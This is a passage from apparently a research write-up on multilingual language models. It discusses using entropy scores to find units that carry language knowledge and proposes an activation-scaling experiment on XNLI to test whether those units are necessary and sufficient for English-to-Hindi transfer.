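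The entropy score can therefore identify useful places to store new knowledge of a language, even if changing the units' existing activations does not help. This is consistent with the failed fine-tuning by Mondal and colleagues, who used only English task data and so gave the model no new information about Hindi.

A single experiment could test both necessity and sufficiency. Researchers could fine-tune a model on English XNLI, multiply selected units' activations by factors from 0 to 2, and measure accuracy in Hindi and English at each setting. If factors below 1 lowered accuracy in Hindi but not in English, the units would be necessary for transfer and not just for the task. If factors above 1 raised accuracy in Hindi, strengthening the units would be sufficient to improve it. For comparison, researchers should also scale random units that add vectors as large as those of the selected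 units.
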